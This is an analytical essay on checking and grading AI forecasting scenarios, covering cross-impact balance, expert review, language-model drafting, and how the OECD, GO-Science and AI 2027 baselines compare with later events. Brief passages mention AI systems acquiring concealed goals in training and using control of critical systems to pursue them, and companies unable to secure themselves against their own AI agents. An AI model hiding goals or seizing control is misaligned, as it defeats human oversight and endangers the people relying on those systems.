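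A bold claim can stay in the draft if the writer marks it as an assumption. The OECD does this with the 10 per cent speed-up in its accelerating scenario. The scenario is no less dramatic for admitting that the figure is a guess, and a reader who prefers 3 per cent can look up the date for that rate instead.

Readers can miss an assumption if it is stated far from the claims that depend on it. In GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, AI systems accidentally acquire concealed goals in training and use their control of critical systems to pursue them. GO-Science says in its list of limitations that its higher-capability scenarios reflect assumptions, but someone who opens the report at Take-Off will find the concealed goals described in the same present tense as everything else. A short list of assumptions at the top of each scenario would solve this without repeating "we assume" throughout the text.

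A writer who labels a claim as an assumption still has to defend it and say which other claims depend on it. Relying on assumptions is a bigger problem in a baseline than in an alternative scenario, which can be useful because it is built around one daring assumption. Readers expect a baseline to continue present trends, so it has much less room for such assumptions. If its main events depend on assumptions rather than trends, it should be called an alternative scenario.

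## How is the whole set checked, and do the checks work?

An audit that checks a scenario set one sentence at a time can miss faults that appear only when someone compares the scenarios. Several scenarios may depend on the same weak result, or all of them may lean the same way. The baseline may contain a breakthrough, or a scenario may combine outcomes that could not last together. Teams can look for these faults by comparing scenarios, scoring how factors affect one another, bringing in outside reviewers or using software. The evidence on whether these checks improve judgement is mixed, and most of it comes from fields other than AI.

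### Comparing the scenarios

To find evidence that several scenarios depend on, a writer can draw a grid with the scenarios as rows and the main results as columns, then mark each cell where the scenario would change if the result were wrong. If a column is marked in every row, an error in that result would affect every scenario. The grid is the author's suggestion; the published teams don't describe one.

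CFG uses RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of seven machine-learning research tasks, to project how far AI automates AI research. A score of 0 is the solution a system starts from, and 1 is a strong reference solution. The projections for all ten endings start from 0.75, the score Claude 3.5 reached in 2024. The team estimates that the score then rises in steps of roughly 0.05 to 0.1 in the slower scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in the faster ones. CFG considers the differences between scenarios more informative than any single figure. But if 0.75 was too high, all ten projections are too high, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

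Different sets of scenarios can also share evidence. CFG took its upper limits for computing power partly from *AI 2027*, and two people from AI Futures, which published that scenario, were among CFG's reviewers. If the two publications agree about computing power, their agreement is little more evidence than a single estimate.

GO-Science's five scenarios contain only three accounts of what AI can do, because the two slower scenarios describe capabilities in nearly the same words, and so do the two on-trend ones. This makes it easy to see what the other factors change, but a mistake about on-trend capabilities will appear in both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy.

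The first step in checking a set of scenarios for lean is to write down the range of each feature across the set, including its dates. In both of GO-Science's slower scenarios, AI progress slows after 2028 and markets correct in 2028. No scenario has a slowdown that begins in 2026 or 2027, so a department could test its plans against all five and never consider an early slowdown. The team did correct a different lean by adding Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities, after a 2023 set that mostly left out benign futures.

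A team can also admit that its analysis favors one future. Sarma and colleagues write that their analysis largely assumes continued investment and scaling, and that they don't develop the alternative of a long stagnation. Readers then know to look elsewhere for a stagnation scenario.

To find a breakthrough hidden in the baseline, the writer can check whether each main event follows from a measured rate, an announced plan or a law already passed. GO-Science's on-trend scenarios do well on technology, since progress comes from enlarging existing designs, making algorithms more efficient and improving the software around the models. They do less well on politics. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents lead allies, including the EU and the Five Eyes countries, to agree on safety standards for the most capable systems. Such an agreement is possible, but it would be a diplomatic breakthrough.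 A planner who chose this scenario as a baseline because its capabilities are on trend would also be assuming the agreement.

Contradictions are easiest to find by comparing two answers at a time. Ruling out one pair of answers to CFG's yes-or-no questions removes 128 of its 512 combinations, so each judgement matters a great deal. One pair CFG excludes is an escalating race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because AI would probably not become a security priority without that automation. But CFG defines the race as both governments launching big projects, such as investments of more than $10 billion. They might do so because they expected automation to come, so the pair isn't a contradiction, even if some people find it unlikely.

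CFG also rules out futures in which, without an international agreement, one developer is a year ahead of all others while the American lead over China is narrow. It defines a narrow lead as less than a year in its list of questions, but as at least a year in its explanation of the exclusion. Under the first definition, the two outcomes conflict only if the leading developer is American. A Chinese developer a year ahead of everyone would satisfy both conditions, so the rule also removes a future that many governments would want to examine.

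### Scoring how the factors interact

Checking pairs shows which outcomes can coexist, but not whether a whole combination would be stable. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced a method for testing stability in 2006, called cross-impact balance. Analysts divide each factor into a few states and score how strongly each state promotes or restrains every state of the other factors, usually from −3 to +3. To test a combination, they add up the scores that each possible state of a factor receives from the other factors' chosen states. The combination is self-consistent if no factor has another state with a higher total than the chosen one.

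The scores below are invented. Each factor has two states, so the table gives only the effect on the higher state. The effect on the lower state is the same number with the opposite sign.

| Influence of | On fast capability growth | On wide adoption | On high job displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow capability growth | – | −2 | −1 |
| Fast capability growth | – | +2 | +1 |
| Narrow adoption | 0 | – | −2 |
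| Wide adoption | +1 | – | +2 |
| Low displacement | 0 | 0 | – |
| High displacement | 0 | −1 | – |

Wide adoption helps capability because revenue pays for larger training runs. High displacement restrains adoption because people who lose their jobs oppose it.

Three factors with two states each make eight combinations. In the next table, a positive total favours the higher state, a negative total favours the lower one, and zero allows either.

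| Capability, adoption, displacement | Capability total | Adoption total | Displacement total | Self-consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, narrow, low | 0 | −2 | −3 | Yes |
| Slow, narrow, high | 0 | −3 | −3 | No |
| Slow, wide, low | +1 | −2 | +1 | No |
| Slow, wide, high | +1 | −3 | +1 | No |
| Fast, narrow, low | 0 | +2 | −1 | No |
| Fast, narrow, high | 0 | +1 | −1 | No |
| Fast, wide, low | +1 | +2 | +3 | No |
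| Fast, wide, high | +1 | +1 | +3 | Yes |

In the combination of fast growth, wide adoption and high displacement, adoption receives +2 from capability and −1 from displacement. Its total is +1, so it stays wide. Displacement receives +1 and +2, a total of +3, so it stays high. If displacement is low instead, its total is still +3, which favours high displacement, so the combination fails.

The result depends heavily on the score of +2 for fast capability growth's effect on wide adoption, a link that GO-Science admits its scenarios "generally assume". If that score is 0, adoption's total falls to −1, and the combination of fast growth, wide adoption and high displacement is no longer self-consistent. The combination of fast growth, narrow adoption and low displacement becomes self-consistent instead.

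Changing one score has turned a scenario of mass displacement into one where AI is very capable but employers use it sparingly. None of GO-Science's scenarios describes that future. GO-Science rates adoption on a five-point scale as 4 in Augmented Growth and 5 in Transformation Economy, and in Take-Off an arms race speeds up adoption.

The method can also expose a missing cause, which may be the most useful thing it does. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 for capability, but displacement is 2 in one and 4 in the other. With only two states per factor, both scenarios have fast growth and wide adoption, so they differ only in displacement. Displacement's total doesn't depend on its own state, so both scenarios could be self-consistent only if that total were exactly zero. Something outside the table has to explain the difference. GO-Science's explanation is that laws,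 social preferences and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in the work in Augmented Growth. An analyst using cross-impact balance would have to add that as a fourth factor.

The method has fairly serious weaknesses. The scores are opinions, and a full table for six factors with five states each needs 750 of them. A self-consistent combination is also stable, but not necessarily likely on a particular date. With the original scores, the combination of fast growth and narrow adoption fails because adoption should catch up, but that might take ten years, and a scenario for 2030 could accurately describe the middle of that change. When a combination fails, the writer should ask what is holding it in place before deciding whether to delete it.

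### Outside reviewers

GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts on its original set and tested the 2026 scenarios in expert workshops and peer review. After the peer review, it separated job displacement from adoption and moved limits on data and computing power from the question of who controls AI to the question of how capable AI becomes. Reporting such changes is good practice because readers can see that the reviewers affected more than the wording.

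CFG gives the fullest account of its reviewers. It recruited 20 experts from academia, civil society and government, and excluded anyone with direct ties to industry. The reviewers received a first draft in September 2024 and joined structured sessions that November. Everyone could comment on the draft's plausibility and gaps, while specialists also answered questions about their own fields, such as whether AI could help someone develop a biological weapon.

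CFG had assumed that a state-backed arms race would lead to open conflict. After reviewers suggested that rival powers might avoid war and remain divided for a long time, CFG gave the scenario an ending for each possibility.

This process had gaps, most of which CFG acknowledges. Some experts couldn't take part fully. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive open model after the November sessions, and the team updated its scenarios in response, without another structured round of outside comments. The published list of reviewers also includes three of CFG's own senior fellows, who know the subject but aren't outsiders.

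Reviewers who share a team's assumptions will probably miss what the team missed. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent critics attack the core assumptions of influential forecasting models, and they value structured disagreement above consensus. They made a good start by getting comments from both Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who has argued that AI will spread gradually, as earlier technologies did.

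A scenario team could go further and ask each of several reviewers with opposing views which scenario they find least credible, which sentence makes it so, and what evidence would change their mind. A sentence that both sides reject is probably wrong. If only one side rejects it, the team may have found a critical uncertainty that belongs in the set.

Experts asked whether scenarios are plausible may not check the arithmetic. The OECD had experts review its drafts, but the published report still contained the inconsistent row on scientific tasks. Someone has to recalculate the numbers separately.

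### Software that writes or checks scenarios

Language models can draft scenarios quickly, and the RAND study by Sarma and colleagues describes in detail what drafting with them involves. The study is a review of AI forecasting rather than a scenario set, but a scenario team would face much the same problems. The lead researcher wrote structured outlines, and GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the prose from them between October and December 2025. The researchers criticised the drafts and asked for revisions, repeating this dozens of times.

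The drafts cited papers that didn't exist, gave wrong publication years and attributed quotations to the wrong people. They also contained outdated facts, merged separate concepts and made claims sound more certain than they were in the source. This last error is especially hard to catch because the source is real and the sentence sounds reasonable. Before publication, each co-author independently checked every reference, partly with language models and partly without.

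Sarma and colleagues saw no sign that the errors pushed the analysis in one direction, though they watched for blind spots that the models might share. A team that uses one model to draft and another to check faces the same risk, because the check is not independent when both models were trained on much of the same text.

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents a program of the same name, which is a logic solver rather than a language model. An analyst lists the actors, what each wants and can do, what must be true before each action and what the action changes. The analyst also states what the organisation is worried about and what it expects to happen. The solver then searches for every chain of events up to a set length and returns one story for each distinct outcome.

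The program rejects any story that breaks its rules. Each action must serve the actor's aims, respond to another actor's move, or prepare for an action that does either. Events must connect, and the ending must matter to the organisation and differ from what it expected. No step may contain a forbidden combination. In a simplified version of Shell's 1972 oil scenarios, for example, an embargo requires a united cartel, so the cartel can't split while the embargo is in force. Cross-impact balance would check only the final combination.

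In the Shell example, 14 chains of up to three events are possible, including the one in which nothing happens. The rules leave two scenarios, one in which war leads to an embargo and one in which the cartel splits and the economy grows.

Abdelwahed and colleagues then ran the program on relations among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States as they stood on 1 January 2021. With up to five events, it produced eight scenarios, which together put five of the 15 pairs of countries at war. Three of those five pairs had fought by 1 January 2026 (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten had.

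Five pairs picked at random would have had about a 2 per cent chance of including all three wars, by the author's calculation. However, Abdelwahed and colleagues already knew about the wars when they built the model, and they present the result as an illustration, not a standalone test. They also counted a two-day exchange of strikes as a war, a looser definition than the one the program used for its starting position.

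A second trial, on shipping routes, shows what the method can miss. The program found that container lines might divert from the Suez Canal, as they did from December 2023. It missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024, because a stoppage takes more than five events to reach in the model. Its results for Panama couldn't include moving cargo by rail, because the model had no railways.

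Abdelwahed and colleagues did not test the program on AI, but the same limits would apply. They had an established list of event types for conflicts and found it much harder to build a model without one. The program also represents gradual change only roughly, in a few fixed levels, so it may suit the political events around an AI baseline better than the growth of capabilities.

### Do the checks help?

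Reviewing a scenario can mean very different things. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) examined 59 papers from the previous decade that used scenarios to explore new technologies, 21 of them mainly about AI. Only three papers had the researchers both write and evaluate the scenarios without other participants. Language models wrote the scenarios in two.

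In the papers that Barnett and colleagues reviewed, the people who evaluated scenarios were often the ones who had written them. This happened in 12 of the 17 papers in which participants helped to create the scenarios. Of the 21 papers that only consulted participants, 14 used separate evaluators, but these consultations mostly aimed to find out how people saw a technology and its effects, which doesn't test whether a scenario is sound. The review's figures therefore describe who took part, and can't establish how often evaluation improved the scenarios.

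Psychology offers a clear reason for caution, because even professional analysts can give a detailed scenario a higher probability than one of its parts. For a 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events, although two events together can't be more probable than one of them.

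The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made the story easier to believe. This is a problem for expert review because reviewers who are asked whether scenarios are plausible may favour the one with the most convincing details. Asking reviewers to judge the outcomes alone before they read the stories might reduce the effect.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, described a related problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had experts work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. They raised their estimates for many of the outcomes they imagined, so much that their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 per cent. The experts most open to different ideas usually made better forecasts, but they were more prone to this error. They could see how almost anything might happen, and they gave each possibility too much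 weight.

Other experiments have been more encouraging. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that scenario planning reduced the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues found in 2015 that using several scenarios did not change experts' overall confidence in long-range investments, but did lead them to favour more flexible options. Abdelwahed and colleagues, citing a 2023 review of reviews, say the evidence on whether scenario planning counters bias is mixed.

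These findings can all be true, because the studies measured different things. Working through scenarios may help people choose flexible plans while making their probability estimates worse. This is another reason to assign probabilities to measurable outcomes rather than to the stories.

None of these experiments used AI scenarios, and none tested cross-impact balance or a grid of shared evidence. Some checks hardly need a trial, because anyone can see when a definition changes between two pages or when ten projections start from the same score. The checks of uncertain value are those that depend on judgement, such as expert review and cross-impact scores.

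A team could test these checks without waiting until 2030. It could plant a known number of faults in a draft set, such as a disguised breakthrough or a date that every scenario shares, and randomly split reviewers into two groups. One group would read the draft as usual, and the other would also use the grid and the scoring table. The team would count how many planted faults each group found and how many sound passages it wrongly rejected.

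## How do baselines compare with what then happened?

A baseline that ends in 2030 can go wrong within months. By March 2026, a month after the OECD published its scenarios, the best AI systems were already completing longer software tasks than its projections implied. *AI 2027*, one of the best-known AI scenarios, instead overestimated how fast AI would progress in its first year. How large either error looks depends partly on how progress is measured and how forecasts are graded, which the writers could have decided before publication.

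### Fixing the test in advance

A signpost is most useful if people can't argue afterwards about what it showed. The writer therefore names the statistic and its publisher, works out what value each scenario implies on a set date, and decides what to do if the publisher changes its method. The writer chooses the date carefully because scenarios in a set often look alike at first.

In three of the OECD's four scenarios, the length of software task that AI completes with a 50% success rate starts at 137 minutes and first doubles after seven months, so the three paths are identical until then. By the author's calculation, the length in October 2027, two years after the OECD's evidence cut-off, would be 14.5 hours in Progress Slows, 24.6 in Progress Continues and 36.2 in Progress Accelerates. METR's estimate for a single model can be off by a factor of about two in either direction, which is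 more than the gap between neighbouring scenarios. Even if METR had longer test tasks, one measurement in late 2027 probably couldn't show which scenario was happening. A writer who did this calculation before publication would look for an indicator that changes sooner, such as the number of large data centres companies have cancelled.

Grading a prediction can take judgement even when the rules are clear. Each prediction in the annual State of AI Report (2026) names an event, a threshold and a deadline about a year away. The report never edits the wording afterwards, and it publishes a reason for every verdict. Of ten predictions from 2025, it graded two as hits, five as partial hits and three as misses. The success rate is 20 per cent if only full hits count, 45 per cent if each partial hit counts as half, and 70 per cent if partial hits count in full. The report's team grades its own predictions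 and advises readers to be suspicious of the partial verdicts.

Graders can also commit in advance to what would change their grades. *Situational Awareness* (2026), an outside grader's scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, lists such conditions.

A signal on a watch list needs a named person to check it, as well as a date and a threshold for entering the baseline. Sarma and colleagues warn against responding automatically when such thresholds are crossed. AI systems have passed professional exams and outgrown benchmarks that were meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute what they mean once AI has crossed them. A workable compromise is to require the baseline's writers to review a particular passage within, say, a month of a threshold being crossed, and to publish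 the outcome even if they change nothing.

### How *AI 2027* came about

In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post describing the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises its accuracy, though that blog belongs to Scott Alexander, who went on to write *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. *Introducing AI 2027* also lists some misses. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he expected largely failed to appear.

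Kokotajlo, Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027* in April 2025. They say they based it on trend extrapolation, wargames and expert feedback. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up its own research. The systems take over all its programming early in 2027 and lead to superintelligence by the end of the year.

The 2025 chapters mostly continue existing trends, so they can be tested much like a baseline. The scenario as a whole isn't a baseline, because its 2027 chapters depend on AI accelerating AI research.

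The team wrote the story one period at a time, asking at each point what would happen next. This method tends to make a scenario too fast, because delays have no upper limit. Suppose a story has five steps, and each most likely takes six months but averages nine because it occasionally takes years. If the writer always picks the most likely duration, the events of the story take 30 months, while the average is 45.

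Lifland discussed the compromises on a podcast, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. A vaguer story would have been more likely to come true, but he thinks working through specific hypotheses is valuable even when each one is improbable. The overall timeline was close to lead author Kokotajlo's median estimate when the team started writing. By publication his median had moved to 2028, but the team kept the story in 2027, so the year in the title was already a year earlier than his central forecast.

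### The dispute over the timelines model

The team also published a quantitative model to support its dates. One version extrapolated METR's task lengths and gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. In a long critique published in June 2025, the blogger titotal objected that such a curve becomes infinite on a fixed date and that the team had given little evidence for choosing it. The OECD later used the same 10 per cent figure for its accelerating scenario.

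The objection is serious. As with the OECD's accelerating curve, all the doublings together take ten times as long as the first, whatever the starting level. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the curve becomes infinite after 45 months, whether AI systems can now handle hour-long tasks or only one-second tasks. The forecast therefore depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve and relatively little on what METR measured.

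titotal also pointed out that a curve the team had shown in public didn't match its model. Lifland replied at length, accepted several of the criticisms and revised the model, but he defended using rough models for decisions that people have to make anyway.

The mistaken graph later affected the scenario's grade. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80 per cent success, as measured by METR, has grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on the graph.

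The model put the arrival of a superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he allowed for mistakes nobody had found yet. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he wrote that 2030 now looked closer to right. By then the team had replaced the model with a new one.

### How the team graded itself

In February 2026 the team compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened. It expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast.

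| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth in computing power | – | Mostly on pace |

Overall, progress ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, but the figure depends on how the AI Futures Project averaged its results. Averaging over categories of prediction gives between 58 and 66 per cent, while averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The team preferred the categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less informative than what AI can do. This is a good reason for the choice, which also lowered the team's own score.

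The worst grade was for "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's research on AI software. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed to its pace of only 17 per cent and objected that the overall figure mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres. One of the scenario's authors replied that the uplift grade was so low mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of the starting level. METR's trial, in which AI slowed experienced programmers down, came out after *AI 2027* and persuaded the team that uplift in early 2025 had been smaller than it had assumed. Its new estimates put uplift at the end of 2025 at about the level it had originally estimated for the start of the year. Both the prediction and the outcome are the team's own estimates, so the grade reflects changes in the team's opinion as well as changes in actual uplift.

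To turn a pace into a date, the team stretches the scenario's calendar:

new date = April 2025 + (months from April 2025 to the event in the scenario) / pace

In the scenario, coding is fully automated after about 21 months and superintelligence arrives after about 33. At 0.65 times that pace, these would take 32 and 51 months, which gives December 2027 and mid-2029 and matches the team's dates. The team then allows for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This adjustment delays the start by about half a year and comes from the new model, which nobody can grade yet.

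The team later raised its estimate to "more like 75%", and its August 2026 update put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 65 per cent because the team dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one with the poor SWE-bench result, and its late-2025 predictions about computing power. It also split its estimate of uplift into separate estimates for public and internal AI systems. Removing predictions whose dates have passed makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it means a higher figure doesn't prove that progress has sped up.

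*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes the scenario's written predictions for early 2026, in the chapter "Coding Automation", as very accurate and those for mid-2026 as more of a miss. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects and gives priority to acquiring computing power, which as far as the team knows hasn't happened. The scenario's leading company also has security good enough to keep out major criminal groups and disgruntled employees. The team doubts that the real companies have reached that level, because they can't yet secure themselves against their own AI agents. The largest error concerned how much the public thinks about AI. The survey used to measure this had shown no progress, and the team wonders whether it chose the wrong one.

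Forecasters find it hardest to grade their own predictions when the wording is loose. The team had predicted that AI systems in real use would cause no further incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The team lists this as a potential counterexample but doesn't decide whether it counts, because a footnote had excluded behaviour that users prompted, and this behaviour was only partly prompted. A reader of the grading objected to another prediction, that companies would update their models "frequently", because the team had never defined the word.

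Outsiders disagreed about how closely AI was keeping to the scenario's schedule. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a forum post, found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and concluded that reality was only about a month behind. But the scenario was then only six months old, so events had taken six months to cover five, a pace of about 83 per cent, which isn't far from the team's later grades. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* argued that AI agents were falling behind, although a commenter thought that OSWorld, a test of how well agents use a computer, probably had serious grading faults.

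The team has published overall grades from 58 to 90 per cent. If the pace stays constant, all of them imply full coding automation between March 2027 and April 2028. That range is narrow, but the assumption of a constant pace is the weakest part of the method. A good grade for the chapters that continue trends is limited evidence for the later chapters, in which AI research accelerates itself.

### Cautious baselines that were too slow

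The OECD's seven-month doubling time proved too long almost immediately. Extending GPT-5's score of 137 minutes at that rate from the OECD's October 2025 cut-off gives less than four hours for March 2026, far below METR's estimates for the leading models. However, METR had changed its set of tasks in January, which raised GPT-5's score to 214 minutes. The fairest comparison therefore starts from the new score and from GPT-5's release in August 2025.

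| Model | OECD's path | Same doubling time from GPT-5's revised score | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.4 hours | 6.5 hours | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 3.7 hours | 7.1 hours | At least 16 hours |

The middle columns are the author's calculations. On the OECD's path, AI systems reach 16 hours around June 2027, so Mythos Preview was about 15 months early. Starting from the revised score removes nearly half of that lead. The revision matters even more for Opus 4.6, because METR's estimate falls to 7.2 hours without the publicly available tasks, close to the 6.5 hours that a seven-month doubling time predicts. Mythos Preview's estimate is more than twice the revised path's value, which makes it much harder to argue, as one could from Opus 4.6 alone, that the OECD had the right rate and the wrong starting point. However, METR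 can't measure reliably at that length.

None of the OECD's four scenarios would have done better. Even the fastest, in which progress accelerates, starts with the same seven-month doubling, so a planner who had prepared for it would also have expected less than four hours in March 2026.

Expert forecasts have also been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters about AI, asked what score AI would reach in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert forecast was 14 per cent, but GPT-5.2 has reached 33 per cent on one of the test's problem sets. Its score may differ on the other sets, so the comparison is better evidence that the experts guessed too low than of how far off they were.

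Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and practised forecasters both underestimated progress, and some results were at the far upper end of what they had thought possible. By the second year the AI experts had improved, but the practised forecasters, who knew less about AI, were still too low. More recently, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's mid-January forecast of METR's task lengths looked clearly too conservative by early March.

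A single low estimate can distort a model. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published an influential forecast of when AI would transform the economy. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by Scott Alexander, who found that she had been close on spending and on the price of computing power. But she assumed that algorithms improved by 30 per cent a year, when the true figure was about 200. Over five years, efficiency grows 3.7-fold at 30 per cent a year and 243-fold at 200. Her figure came mainly from one paper about progress on AlexNet, an early image-recognition system. Later research found that algorithms improve far more slowly on easy tasks like AlexNet's than on tasks at the limit of what AI can do. Cotra had said she was least sure of this number.

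Forecasters have erred in both directions about AI. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the surveyed forecasters overestimated benchmark scores. For example, they expected a best score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 81. The same people underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Speeding up every trend to correct for a supposed tendency to underestimate AI would have made the benchmark forecasts worse. The record instead supports checking each trend against its newest values and widening the range around it.

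### Two British editions

The UK government's 2023 scenarios for AI in 2030 became outdated quickly, and GO-Science replaced them in June 2026 with a new set for the same year. In one of the 2023 scenarios, AI Disappoints, the best systems of 2030 are only slightly more advanced than those of 2023. That future was effectively impossible by the time the new set came out, because chatbots had given way to agents that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves.

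The politics and the economy had changed too. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive system in January 2025, American policy turned from safety towards growth, and ChatGPT went from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. The critical uncertainties GO-Science had identified in 2023 still applied, but the evidence for them was out of date. GO-Science rewrote that evidence from scratch and kept the uncertainties almost unchanged, apart from some new names and the separate treatment of job losses.

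In the new edition, GO-Science raised the bottom of its capability range as well as the middle, so even the lowest score represents systems well beyond today's. The evidence favours this, since companies can gain a good deal just by building better products around existing models. But the set now has no true plateau scenario, so a department that relied on it alone would have nothing to compare events with if progress stopped in 2026. The OECD kept such a future in its Progress Stalls scenario, and the appliedAI Institute gives its own version a 5 per cent chance.

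The new edition could go out of date faster than the first. It cites a rise in task lengths from about 4 minutes to 12 hours in 23 months, which is a doubling about every three months. GO-Science didn't project this rate forward, and its scenarios mostly describe which tasks people will still do better than AI in 2030. Such broad descriptions will probably stay accurate longer than a projected number, but they are harder to grade.

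### Keeping a set current

The appliedAI Institute tries to avoid new editions by publishing a "living outlook". AI tools monitor the news, pick out signals and draft an assessment of what they mean for the three projections. Experts review the summaries and assessments. The institute warns that the tools may miss some developments and misinterpret others. Reviewers can catch misinterpretations, but they will not notice a missed development unless they also search for developments themselves.

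On 24 November 2026, the outlook still listed 6 August as the date of both its last update and its last expert review. Readers can't tell whether the published probabilities were still the institute's view that day or whether nobody had looked at them for 15 weeks. A dated note reading "reviewed, no change" would solve this and take a minute to write.

Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. They recommend continuously tracking several indicators, including task lengths, scores on private benchmarks and AI researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them. They also warn that one popular indicator, the share of AI research that AI systems do, is easy to misread. A rising share may mean that progress is about to accelerate, or only that companies need more automation to keep up their present pace.

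The *AI 2027* team has changed its signposts as the old ones wore out. Its model relied on METR's task lengths until August 2026, when it added revenue and coding uplift as alternatives. The team now gives uplift the most weight, because nobody knows what task length would correspond to full automation of coding. In the simplest version, the part of uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months to full automation = D × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

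Kokotajlo estimates that AI now speeds up programmers at the leading companies by a factor of 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a factor of 20. This gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which is May 2028. If the present factor were 1.2, the upper end of what METR found in its second trial, the same formula would give 33 months, or May 2029. Better evidence on the present speed-up could therefore move the forecast by a year. Kokotajlo takes some confidence from getting nearly the same date using task lengths, revenue and speed-up. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the team admits that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

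The August update also makes the forecasts explicitly conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, without intervention to slow it down. Some of the forecasters had already assumed this, while the team's documentation implied the opposite. If a government or a company does slow AI development, graders will no longer be able to mark the forecasts simply right or wrong, and will have to estimate how much of any delay came from the slowdown.

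### How often to revise

Frequent revisions invite people to read too much into each one. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that news reports about its new model contained substantial errors, including a Guardian article headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction". In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update moved it slightly earlier. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project published another update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

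In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the November revision goes in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 "as a baseline scenario rather than a possibility", and he advises against any plan that works only if it arrives that year or only if it doesn't. He also says that many people who revised their views in November were catching up on evidence they should have used months before.

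Suppose a baseline is correct, but each reading of a signpost has a 10 per cent chance of falling outside the expected range through measurement error. A team that checks every quarter and revises after any stray reading has a 34 per cent chance of a needless revision within a year (1 − 0.9⁴). If it waits for two stray readings in a row, the chance falls to about 3 per cent, but the team will respond more slowly when the baseline is wrong. These figures assume that the errors are independent, which they won't be if every reading uses the same flawed set of tasks.

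Waiting for confirmation does little harm if the checks are frequent. If the true doubling time has fallen from seven months to four, the actual level rises a further 25 per cent above the baseline in three months, but after a year it is nearly two and a half times the baseline. Checking often and revising rarely therefore seems better than doing both once a year. A team could publish its signpost readings every quarter but rewrite the scenario only once a year or after two consecutive readings outside the range.

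The baseline can be compared with what happened only if the old edition stays online with its wording intact. If the team quietly adjusts the baseline after each reading, it will always look roughly right, and nobody will be able to work out how wrong it was.
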